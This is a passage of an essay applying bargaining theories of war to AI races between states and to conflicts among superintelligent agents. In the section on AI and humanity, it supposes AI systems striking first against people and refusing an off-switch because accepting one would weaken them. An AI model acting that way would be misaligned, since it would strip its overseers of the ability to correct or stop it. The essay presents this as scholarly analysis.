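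Here peace depends on a false belief, the opposite of what the LessWrong commenter assumed. A declining state with better forecasts attacks while it is still strong. If it notices the shift only after it is complete, it no longer has a reason to attack and stays at peace.

Learning about an opponent's aims can also make war more likely. Powell argues that wars often begin after a state becomes convinced that it faces an enemy it would rather fight than satisfy, as he thinks Britain did with Hitler in 1939. He also doubts that hidden information can explain very long wars, since the two sides in an insurgency usually know each other well after a few years. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten.

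### The advantage of striking first

The odds can also depend on who attacks first. Suppose two evenly matched sides dispute a prize worth 100, war destroys a tenth of it, and whoever strikes first has a 60% chance of winning. Attacking is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54, so each side needs at least 54 to hold back, and together they need 108, more than the whole prize. If striking first raised the chance of winning only to 55%, attacking would be worth 49.5, and both sides would accept an equal split.

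Even with the larger advantage, for any particular war there is a deal that both sides prefer. If A attacks, it gets 54 and B gets 36, so both would rather divide the prize 60 to 40. But B would not honour that division, because it could get 54 by attacking first. Powell treats this as another power shift. A side that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, so its own chance of winning falls even though neither army has changed.

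Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone have caused many wars. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had been at peace with the same weapons before that summer. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of deals that will hold, which makes other obstacles to a settlement more dangerous.

### Prizes that bring power

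Some of the things states fight over make their owner stronger. Whoever holds the Golan Heights, which Israel captured in 1967, has a military advantage in the next war, and so a stronger position in the next negotiation. A side might be willing to give up such territory if no further demands would follow, but it has to expect them. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use the advantage to press them for more.

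Fearon found that disputes of this kind need not end in war. If each small piece of territory changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the side that wants more can take one slice at a time, each just small enough that its rival would do no better by fighting than by giving way. The rival may eventually lose a great deal this way. Bargaining fails when a small concession changes those odds greatly, as when the next slice contains a mountain pass.

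Powell shows that the size of the shift in power needed to cause war depends on who makes the offers. If the side growing stronger makes them, it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Its rival gets nothing to make up for its lost strength, so any sudden jump in the odds of winning can lead to war if both sides are patient enough. If the weakening side makes the offers, it keeps those savings itself. When war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, the weakening side will then fight only to stop its rival's chance of winning from jumping by more than about 11 percentage points.

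### Prizes that no one can divide

Fearon treated indivisible prizes as a separate but uncommon explanation for war. Powell argues that they are another commitment problem. In the first example, where war was worth 50 to A and 30 to B, both would rather draw lots with the same odds as war and avoid the losses from fighting.

However, the loser of the lottery may not accept the result. If B loses, it gets nothing, but it can still expect 30 from a war. If A loses, it can expect 50 from a war. Each would therefore fight after losing, so the lottery would not prevent war. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

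The same argument applies to sides that like risk. There may be no fixed division that satisfies them, but a lottery gives them the same gamble as war without the destruction, as long as they can bind themselves to the outcome. It also applies to the LessWrong commenter's proposal that two superintelligences simulate a war and accept the result. Even if they agree on who won the simulation, the loser may still have a chance of winning a real war. An accurate simulation would not be enough to make the result binding, though agents that could inspect each other's workings might be able to do so.

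### When deterrence costs more than war

Powell describes another way fully informed states can end up at war, which doesn't require any change in the odds. Most of the models so far count the cost of fighting but not the cost of the armies that prevent it. Suppose two states each have an income of 50 a year and must spend 10 of it on arms to deter the other, which leaves each with 40 to enjoy. A war would permanently destroy 15 of their combined income of 100, but the winner would no longer need an army and could enjoy the remaining 85. If the odds are even, each state can expect an average of 42.5 a year from war, compared with 40 from peace. Two patient states would therefore both prefer war to this expensive peace.

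Both states would do better still to disarm and enjoy 50 each, but a state that disarmed would invite an attack. If both are very patient, at least one prefers war whenever the war would destroy less than the two spend on deterring each other. This leaves aside any further advantage from arming for an attack.

Powell finds this reasoning in a letter that President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union but worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely would lead to war or some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans might have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". More intelligent states would make the same comparison, though they might also find cheaper ways to deter an attack or check that a rival had disarmed.

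### Whether fighting solves the problem

In the two-pie example, war ends the commitment problem because the winner takes everything. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, object that most wars don't end this way. By their count, 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended without total military victory. If two states can settle a war while the rising one can still break its promises, it is unclear why they couldn't have settled before fighting.

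Their answer is a model in which war is a series of battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one. A side that attacks by surprise is safe from collapse in that battle, while its victim may collapse. A large shift of power is necessary for war in this model but not sufficient. Peace also depends on whether each side can credibly threaten to fight on long enough to make a surprise attack unprofitable. Often it can't, because the attacker knows that a victim that survived the surprise would rather settle quickly. As the fighting destroys more resources, there is less to gain from continuing, and the threats become credible enough to support peace. By then the losses may exceed the value of the prize, and both sides may be worse off than when they started.

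Both sides are fully informed throughout this war, even though it looks stupid because they spend more than the prize is worth and then agree to stop. Both want peace as soon as possible, so their threats are not credible.

### Ways to restore a deal

The two-pie example also suggests several ways to avoid war, such as slowing the shift. Suppose we cut the two days into four half-days, each with a pie of 0.5, and the declining side's chance of winning falls in equal steps from 80% to 63%, 47% and 30%. If the declining side makes the offers, it can now get about 1.5 from peace, compared with 1.44 from attacking at the start. The rising side's war payoff never exceeds 0.5, because by the time it is strong there is little left to fight over.

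An outside guarantor could also make the rising side's promise believable. If the rising side breaks the 1.5 to 0.5 treaty tomorrow, it can push its rival down to 0.27 and gain 0.23. A penalty larger than 0.23 would make breaking the treaty unprofitable, but it is hard to find anyone able to impose one, especially on the strongest powers.

Failing that, the rising side can give away some of its future strength. Fearon notes that it may have good reason to, since this can save it from attack. In the example, raising the declining side's chance of winning tomorrow from 30% to 38% would be enough, provided that the declining side makes tomorrow's offer. Similarly, European states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals to make matching gains.

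Foresight helps with all of these remedies, because a state that sees a shift coming years ahead has time to find allies, build up its own strength or negotiate limits. An early warning may therefore lead to an early attack or to a treaty that would have been impossible with a late warning, depending on whether any of these arrangements can be made to last.

### Fear of a rival's AI

Several writers apply this theory to the possibility that one state will develop far more capable AI than its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what would happen if other governments expected the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely. A rival that feared for its survival might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince such a rival that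 it would not abuse its power.

They find that a costly signal can show that a state is willing to fight but may fail to show that it is peaceful. Suppose an American government spends a fortune just to prove its good intentions. A government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would spend the same amount, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack, so a rival could not infer either government's intentions from the spending.

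A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but it must exceed what an aggressive government would gain from domination. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States broke its word. They also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and systems that would automatically disable important American assets after an American first strike. They acknowledge serious problems with all of these. A penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country made vastly richer by AI, and an automatic system would have to be hard to fool. A government that means its promise may also change its mind later, or be replaced by one that never made the promise.

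More capable AI could help states monitor arms agreements and make binding commitments, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. But a state would have to put these arrangements in place before its rival decided that time was running out.

Patell and Guest think reassurance is much easier if the rival is unsure what is coming. Suppose a preventive war would leave the rival 20 units worse off and domination would leave it 100 units worse off. The rival then has reason to attack only if it thinks domination is more than 20% likely. If it sees an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an even chance that the United States would get one if so, and an even chance that the United States would then abuse it, the overall risk is only 12.5%. A rival with better foresight might learn that it would not be dominated, but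 it might instead become certain that it would be, and then it would attack.

Researchers disagree about whether governments would see the danger this way. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews reasons for and against the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would follow: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's AI programme, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think war would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

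Much also depends on whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. Fearon argued in 2025 that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. In that case the power shift might be too small to justify a war. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, concludes that if deterrence survived, the winner of an AI race would not rule the world, and that if deterrence failed, the race would be a grave danger whoever won.

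Slowing AI development would make each shift in power smaller, which would ease the commitment problem, but it might also prolong the uncertainty and so worsen the information problem. In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before human-level AI arrives, when states are more likely to miscalculate.

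### Conflict between AI and humanity

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the same model to a conflict between people and AI systems that have roughly human-level power and different goals. He expects power shifts to be unusually large and fast because AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may increasingly improve themselves. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this self-improvement may already be visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents. If people expect AI to become much stronger, they have a reason to act while they can still win. The AI systems may foresee this and strike first.

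Goldstein adds that the things people and an AI would most obviously bargain over would themselves shift power. People might want a reliable off-switch, but an AI that accepted one would be weaker in every later dispute. The AI might want the right to improve itself, which would make it stronger. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right would shift power somewhat.

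This seems too pessimistic for gradual improvements. Fearon's result about territory shows that rational sides can avoid war when each concession changes the odds only a little, and small, checkable increases in capability might meet that condition. An off-switch is harder to concede gradually if it gives people complete control as soon as it works. Sudden new abilities would be more dangerous for the same reason. Goldstein proposes limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and on the use of AI to improve AI. Both sides would still need a way to make sure nobody broke those limits.

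The model is less useful if one side becomes overwhelmingly stronger than the other. Goldstein points out that the stronger side then loses almost nothing by fighting, and compares the weaker side to ants under a person's foot. The bargaining range shrinks almost to nothing, so the best deal the weaker side can hope for is hardly better than defeat.

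## Theory: clashing commitments, spite, and leaders who do not pay

If the rising side in the two-pie example could bind itself to the agreed split, there would be no war. But an agent that can bind itself to a promise can usually also bind itself to a demand, and two binding demands can clash. A war can start this way even if both sides always keep their word and each knows how strong the other is and how much the other would lose by fighting.

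### The advantage of tying one's own hands

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) begins with a case in which two sides would both prefer any of many possible divisions to no deal. Whichever they choose, at least one side would have accepted less, and the other side knows it. "There is no resting place," Schelling writes. A side can get around this problem by giving up its freedom to accept less.

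Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he just says he won't go higher. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying even a dollar more would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

Schelling did not think intelligence was generally an advantage in this kind of bargaining. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is obstinate. A superintelligence might solve this by rewriting itself to be obstinate, but its opponent might do the same.

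If both sides could make absolute commitments and see each other's immediately, whoever made the first firm demand would get it. The outcome might be unfair, but it would be peaceful. Commitments can lead to conflict when a side can make them without knowing what the other has done. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, with each letter binding its author as soon as it is signed. Both may sign incompatible demands before either letter arrives, which makes a deal impossible.

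### How both sides come to commit

In the example where A's war payoff is 50 and B's is 30, suppose they will agree on 60 for A and 40 for B if neither commits beforehand. A can commit to demanding 65 and B to demanding 45, but neither can see whether the other has done so.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 55, B gets 45 |
| A commits to 65 | A gets 65, B gets 35 | War: A gets 50, B gets 30 |

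Game theorists call this pattern Chicken, after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Committing leaves a side 5 better off if the other stays flexible and 5 worse off if the other commits, so each side should commit if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to commit. If both put the chance at 40%, A expects 59 from committing and 58 from staying flexible, while B expects 39 and 38. Both therefore commit, and both end up 10 worse off than if neither had.

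Better estimates don't necessarily prevent this. In one equilibrium each side commits half the time, both know these odds, and war breaks out one time in four. Two other equilibria are peaceful because only one side commits, but each side prefers the one where it gets its way. Greedier demands make war more likely, because giving in to them is hardly better than fighting. If the demands were 69 and 49, each side would commit 90% of the time in the corresponding equilibrium, and the risk of war would be 81%.

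Vincent Crawford analysed a game of this kind in 1982, and Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, restates it with simpler payoffs. Two players announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the prize, each player privately learns the penalty for backing down. With probability *q* the penalty is larger than the whole prize, so the player is stuck. Otherwise there is no penalty. If both players are stuck, neither gets anything. Dutta shows that for any *q* there is an equilibrium in which both end up with nothing with probability *q*², and that if *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of that outcome.

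An equal split is unstable because A can expect more by demanding more than half. Suppose *q* is 20%, the prize is 100, and B demands 50. If A demands 65, B will back down unless it is stuck, because A might be stuck. If A is stuck, it gets 65 when B backs down and nothing when B is stuck too, for an average of 52. If A isn't stuck, it does best to back down as well. It then gets 50 if B is stuck and 57.5 if B also backs down, since they split the difference between their demands. That averages 56. Overall, A expects about 55 from demanding 65, compared with 50 from demanding 50.

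Dutta also finds conditions that remove the impasse. Suppose backing down could cost any amount from nothing to more than the prize, and both players learn the costs almost exactly before they decide whether to concede. A greedier demand then makes it harder for the opponent to give way, which discourages greedy demands. If both players face the same cost, or if high costs are likely enough, they always reach agreement. So the risk of impasse depends heavily on how commitments work, even between equally rational players.

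### Races to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worries that the advantage of committing first could push AI systems to commit too soon. His argument concerns agents who care only about the consequences of their choices, not about how the situation arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless its reputation matters enough.

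An agent can commit first without committing earlier in time. If its opponent works out in detail what it has committed to, the opponent is like someone who has already received the letter and can only respond to it. An agent may therefore want to commit before it thinks hard about its opponent. All such agents would be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing while it still knows little.

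Kokotajlo argues that even a superintelligence could be bound by foolish commitments, because it may have made them earlier, when it was less wise. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, but a machine might do it by changing its own code. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that agents have no real need to hurry, because an agent only has to decide before it looks at the other side's commitment, and it can put off looking. The post also proposes penalties that grow with the size of the clash. If both sides demand 51% of a pie, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%. For any equal demands that clash, this rule destroys three times the overlap, so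 small misjudgements waste little, but two demands of 60% would waste 60% of the pie.

A few days later the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception to its commitment and give way to any opponent who committed without knowing about the exception. Agents have a reason to do this, because it avoids some fights and seems unable to encourage opponents who don't know about it. But if agents make this exception, an opponent that commits blindly to an extreme demand does very well, and the race may start again.

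Agents could also make layered conditional commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests a clause under which the sides try a second bargaining procedure if their first commitments clash, and a third if their commitments about the second clash too. A related failsafe, called a safe Pareto improvement, would replace the fight with something both sides prefer. But such a clause works only if the other side has a compatible one. The Center also warns that more credible commitments could increase the losses from conflict by encouraging actors to make threats they may then have to carry out.

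Commitments that lapse leave more room for a deal. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models two negotiators who commit to incompatible offers, where each commitment lapses at a random time. They hold out until one commitment lapses, and then they agree. The faster the commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. By this reasoning, an agent that could bind itself forever would be a more dangerous negotiator than one whose commitments eventually lapse.

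Some agents have no reason to race to commit. Chlaß and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025) analyses a game in which A and B divide 12 euros. A gets 2 if they fail to agree, and A makes the final offer after seeing any commitment by B. A gains nothing by committing, because it can wait and offer what B demands. But a self-interested B that expects this will demand 10, so A avoids a breakdown by giving up all the gains from the deal.

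Adding parties can make bargaining less efficient. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models groups whose members can declare beforehand that they will reject any share below some threshold. If a deal needs everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium that wastes part of what they could share, whereas every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough. Peace among several powers resembles the first case when any of them can reject a settlement by going to war, and they would have to give up that option before they could use majority rule.

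### Choosing among fair divisions

Agents who ask only for what is fair can still make clashing demands, because reasonable standards of fairness can disagree. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a prize of 100, and war would reduce A's payoff by 2 and B's by 30. Dividing the prize in proportion to the odds, as the LessWrong commenter suggested, gives A 60 and B 40. Dividing the gains from peace equally gives each side 16 more than its expected war payoff, which means 74 for A and 26 for B. Both divisions are in the bargaining range. If A insists on equal gains and B insists on the odds, they demand 114 in total and fight, which leaves A with 58 and B with 10 on average.

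Kokotajlo's example uses two standards from economics. The Nash bargaining solution picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose war would leave both sides with nothing, A's utility equals its share, and B's utility is the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives A about 67 percent, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives B about 38 percent, and these shares add up to more than 100 percent. Two AI systems might adopt different standards, commit to punishing anyone who asked for more than their standard allowed, and go to war when they met years later.

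Neither AI has made a mistake in its calculations. A more intelligent agent could work out what each standard implies in more complicated cases, but it couldn't learn from this which standard its opponent had adopted. An agent can also follow any of these standards and still be rational in the economist's sense of having consistent preferences.

An agent could try to discourage demands above its own standard without always fighting over them. Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a proposal of this sort by Yudkowsky. In the table above, suppose A thinks 60-40 is fair and B demands 45. A could accept with a probability just under two thirds and fight otherwise. Since B gets only 30 from war, it would expect slightly less than 40 overall, and would do better to ask for 40. But if B has already bound itself to 45, or honestly thinks 45 is fair, this policy leads to war about a third of the time.

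In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. This view seems about right for conflicts over clashing standards of fairness. Intelligent agents would have strong reasons to look for a common standard before committing to anything, but they might not all find the same one.

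### Preferences that leave little room for a deal

Some agents may have different preferences from those the basic model assumes. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses the term "conflict-prone preferences" for preferences that shrink the range of settlements an agent prefers to fighting, such as spite or a love of risk.

In the original example, A accepts any share above 50 and B accepts any division that gives A less than 70. Now suppose A values a loss of 1 to B as much as a gain of 1 to itself. A will then refuse any share below 60, because the harm that war does to B makes up for A's own losses. If B is equally spiteful, 60-40 is the only division that neither would reject, because each cares only about the gap between them, and a war that costs both sides 10 leaves that gap unchanged. If A wants only to harm B, no deal is possible, because A prefers war to any division that B would prefer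 to war.

An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. Two such agents with different preferred settlements would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that extreme cases of spite or unforgivingness are quite unlikely, but milder versions would still make the other causes of war more dangerous.

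Training could produce spite by accident if it rewards relative scores. Suppose two agents can each earn 50 by cooperating, or one can attack and leave itself with 40 and its rival with 30. If training keeps whichever agent scores higher, it will keep the attacker, even though the attack lowers both scores. Over many rounds, this could favour agents that want to harm their rivals. An AI might also acquire such preferences by learning from human negotiators, who often assume that whatever the other side gains, they must lose. The AI might mistake this error for spite.

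### Leaders who gain from war

Even without spite, a country may fight because the leader who decides on war has different interests from the rest of the country. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) measures this bias by dividing the leader's share of what the country would gain from a war by the leader's share of what it would lose. An unbiased leader has a ratio of 1.

In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. An unbiased leader compares an expected gain of 20 with an expected loss of 30 and prefers peace. A leader with a bias of 3 counts the gain as 60 and attacks unless the other country pays at least 10. An unbiased leader will pay that much, since war would cost the country 10 on average. But if both leaders have a bias of 3, each wants a payment from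 the other. No treaty would satisfy them both, so they go to war even though they agree on the odds and could sign an enforceable treaty.

Jackson and Morelli show that two unbiased leaders who can make payments and enforce treaties never fight. However, their citizens may not want unbiased leaders. A country ends up with 100 if both leaders are unbiased and 110 if only its own leader is biased. If both are biased, each country expects 90. Choosing a biased leader is therefore much like committing to a demand in Chicken.

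A country may also choose its leader before it knows how much a war would yield. If the winner turns out to take 60 instead of 40, a leader with a bias of 3 will want about 17 to stay at peace. The other country will still pay only 10, so they fight. Without payments or treaties, citizens would have no reason to choose a biased leader, so Jackson and Morelli suggest that enforceable treaties may indirectly cause war.

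Davis (2021), in *War as a Redistributive Problem*, points out that bias alone may not be enough to cause a war. Suppose a war would bring arms makers 15 and cost everyone else 40. A government that cared only about the arms makers could instead give them other people's money, and everyone would be better off than with the war. Their influence can lead to war only if such transfers are costly to make. If it takes 45 in taxes to deliver 15 to the arms makers, the war is cheaper even for the people who pay for it. A dictator who fights to stay in power may also be hard to buy off, because once he has stepped down, nobody may be able to guarantee the comfortable retirement he was promised.

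A superintelligence that faithfully served a biased leader would be better at getting him what he wanted. It might also have divided interests of its own, for instance if it consisted of many copies with different tasks and some copies would gain more from a war than others. An agent that could rewrite its own utility function might make itself more aggressive, for the same reason that citizens might choose an aggressive leader.

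### A proposed complete list

In a taxonomy published for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni tried to list every way rational agents can end up in costly conflict. They call a conflict costly if all the agents would have preferred the same alternative outcome. Their full list has six entries, and most of the examples here are discussed above.

| Cause | Example |
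|---|---|
| Private information that a side can't or won't disclose | A makes a low offer because it doesn't know what war would cost B |
| Inability to commit to a deal | The rising side can't promise to keep today's terms |
| A prize that no one can divide, with no way to draw lots | Two princes claim one throne |
| A bad equilibrium when a better one exists | Sound states attack because they expect other sound states to |
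| Miscoordination | A and B both commit, each hoping that the other hasn't |
| Fear of an opponent that punishes cooperation | An agent stays hostile in case its rival treats friendly agents worse |

Their argument for completeness starts with agents who have no secrets. If such agents can make conditional commitments and draw lots together, a theorem by Kalai and colleagues (2010) shows that each efficient outcome that gives every agent more than it could guarantee itself alone is achieved by some equilibrium. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the agents must be unable to commit, unable to draw lots, or uncertain about something that others know. If an efficient equilibrium exists but the outcome is still wasteful, they must have settled into a worse equilibrium or failed to coordinate. Fearon's list omitted these last two failures because he assumed that agents would find an efficient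 equilibrium if one existed.

By definition, the list leaves out wars caused by bad reasoning or by pure spite, where no outcome would suit both sides better than war. It also leaves out the war between two biased leaders if we count only the leaders, since neither would accept any treaty that satisfied the other. If we count the citizens too, the war looks like a failure to commit, because they have no reliable way to pay their leaders to keep the peace.

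Differences in prior probabilities leave a more serious gap. Suppose two AI systems built by different teams share everything they know, but they started from different priors and each still puts its own chance of winning at 90%. Unless war would be very destructive, no division will satisfy both. So they may fight even though neither is hiding anything and both can make binding promises. The war would still be wasteful, because in hindsight both would have preferred some division to the actual result. More evidence would bring their estimates closer, but two superintelligences that had never fought might have little evidence about how such a war would go.

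## Theory: agents that can inspect each other and bind themselves

The strongest argument for peace between superintelligences relies on two abilities that states mostly lack. An AI might open its code and memory to a rival to prove things that a government can only assert. It might also rewrite itself so that it could not break a promise. The LessWrong commenter imagined a negotiation that uses both abilities. One agent claims a hidden advantage but says that revealing it would waste it. The other proposes a way to check the claim and binds itself beforehand to give up a bigger share if the claim is true.

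### When silence gives a side away

Sometimes the ability to prove things is enough to avoid war, without any promises. In the example where A has a 60% chance of winning and a war would cost it 10, suppose B's cost is equally likely to be 5, 15 or 25. Suppose also that when both sides know B's cost, they split the savings from peace equally, which gives B 42.5, 37.5 or 32.5 respectively.

If every B kept quiet about its cost, A might offer the average, 37.5. But a B with a cost of 5 could get 42.5 by proving it. Once those Bs do, a silent B must have a cost of 15 or 25, and A need only offer about 35. A B with a cost of 15 then does better by proving its cost too. Only a B with a cost of 25 gains nothing from proof, so A can infer that any B still silent has that cost. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends A's uncertainty and so removes the gamble that led to war.

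The argument works only if A knows that B could have proved its cost, because otherwise a silent B might be strong but unable to show it. Proof must also take few resources. A participant in a later LessWrong discussion about dath ilan imagined a state whose rival is demonstrating an army of strength 1.1. The state can either keep an army of strength 1 and demonstrate it, or keep an army of strength 1.2 and demonstrate nothing. Only the army it can't demonstrate is stronger than the rival's. Another participant doubted that a small war game would convince a sceptical rival about how a large war would go.

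B must also gain something by revealing its cost of fighting. If B proves that this cost is 5 and A can make a single final offer, A will offer exactly 35, which B could have had by fighting. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses games of this kind, where the informed side does not benefit from full disclosure because the other side then concedes only the minimum. In some equilibria, the informed side is worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

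Finally, unravelling works best when everyone wants to be mistaken for the same thing, as when weak and strong armies all want to look strong. But an army in the north may want its enemy to think it is in the south, while an army in the south wants its enemy to think it is in the north. The enemy then can't infer an army's location from its silence.

### Secrets that proof would destroy

The most serious difficulty is that an agent can lose some of its strength by proving it. Japan faced this problem in 1904. In the same way, if B's advantage is that it has found a flaw in A's computers, A will repair the flaw as soon as it sees the proof.

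*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts Slantchev and Tarar's model of war to show how such a secret prevents peace. In the earlier example of that model, war costs each side 10, and B wins 70% of the time if it is strong and 40% if it is weak. If A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, it offers B 30, so a strong B fights and gets 60 on average.

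Now suppose B could admit inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places in its defences is weak. If A attacked the weak place, it would gain 10 and B would lose 20, but if A attacked the other place, it would lose 15. A won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 2.5 on average. If a strong B admits the inspectors, A will offer it 60 and then attack the weak place, leaving B with 40. B does better by keeping the inspectors out and fighting.

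If B could show its strength and hide its weak point, ordinary unravelling would work again. In an earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems may often be unable to reveal one without the other. An agent that proves something by sharing its source code, or all the parameters of a neural network, may also expose any other information they contain.

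### Disclosure with strings attached

In their solution, B discloses only to an A that has already bound itself. A commits to give B 65 if the inspectors find it strong and 35 if they find it weak, and to leave the weak point alone. B commits to admit inspectors if and only if A has made that commitment. Either type of B then gets 5 more than it otherwise would, and A averages 50 instead of 45.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that something like this is possible in general. Each player submits a device, which is a binding rule that can take the other players' devices into account. If all the other devices are the expected ones, each device reveals its owner's secrets and plays its owner's part in a target outcome, so everyone learns what they need to know to reach it. If a player submits a different device, the others' devices reveal nothing to that player and punish them. So no player gains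 by deviating, as long as the target gives each player at least as much as they could expect when punished without knowing the others' secrets.

The rule "I will disclose if you disclose" could be circular, since each side waits for the other. The devices avoid this by checking which device the other player has submitted rather than what that device will do.

Every efficient outcome that meets the condition on punishment is therefore an equilibrium, including outcomes in which strong types get more and nobody fights. The earlier proof that no procedure can guarantee peace doesn't apply here, because strength can be checked and the sides have given up the right to walk away. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their assumptions as an ideal that no present institution or AI system meets.

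### Inspecting a secret and then forgetting it

A could also make B's disclosure safe by forgetting what it saw. Software might be able to do this on demand, though people can't. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine agents that place copies of themselves in a sealed box. The copies read each other's code in full and send out only the actions and disclosures their commitments require. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

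*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) works out a commercial version. An inventor can't sell an idea without describing it, and a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. In the paper's scheme, each side sends an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read. The inventor's agent explains the invention, and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together, and if not, it deletes everything. Suppose the idea is worth 100 with the buyer's investment and 40 to the inventor alone. Without the hardware there is no sale, and the inventor keeps 40. In the model, the hardware lets them trade, and the inventor gets 70 and the buyer 30.

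Stephenson and colleagues see two problems with replacing the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. First, the buyer has to know what to ask. A buyer who asks only for proof that a machine lifts 10,000 pounds on little fuel may end up with an elephant. Second, the proven fact can itself be valuable. During the Second World War, proof that the United States had achieved a nuclear chain reaction would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends, even if it revealed nothing about the method.

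Real secure hardware sometimes fails, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, who could steal it only by colluding. By their formula, if a theft requires five providers and each has a 20% chance of exposing the theft, the arrangement can protect a secret worth about ten times the penalty each provider would face. With a single provider, it can protect a secret worth only a quarter of the penalty. That may be enough for an invention, but it is hard to see what penalty would be large enough to protect a secret that could decide a war.

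*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) applies the idea directly to war. Each country sends a general to inspect all the other's weapons, the generals negotiate a settlement, and then both forget what they saw so that neither can use the other's tactics in a later attack. However, the terms of the settlement still reveal information. If the treaty gives B much more than A expected, A learns that B has a hidden advantage, even though A's general can't remember what it is.

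### Simulated war

Participants in the dath ilan discussion disagreed about that leak. One proposed that Alice and Bob sign treaties in advance for every possible result of a war, then reveal all their capabilities to a trusted simulator. The simulator announces who would have won and with what probability, and the matching treaty takes effect. If Bob wins the simulation with a secret weapon, Alice learns about the weapon, but she has already agreed to the terms for losing to it. The participant argued that both should accept, since the result is the same as in a real war but without the damage.

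Another commenter replied with a small game in which this fails. Bob has a hidden exploit half the time. War transfers 20 from the loser to the winner, and also lowers the winner's payoff by 2 and the loser's by 10. Alice always wins unless Bob has the exploit and she hasn't prepared for it, in which case her chance is 50%. Preparing lowers her payoff by 3 and makes the exploit useless. Bob may attack at once, offer to surrender 20, or offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator sees whether he has the exploit and awards Alice 0 if he does and 20 if he doesn't. If Bob makes an offer, Alice may accept it, attack, or prepare and then attack. The table gives Alice's payoffs if Bob always offers arbitration.

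| Alice's reply | Bob has the exploit | Bob has no exploit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Attack unprepared | −6 | 18 | 6 |
| Prepare, then attack | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Alice's best choice is to prepare and attack, so universal arbitration is not an equilibrium. The commenter found 17 equilibria, all with some risk of war. The numbers are correct. In the most peaceful equilibria, war breaks out about 47% of the time.

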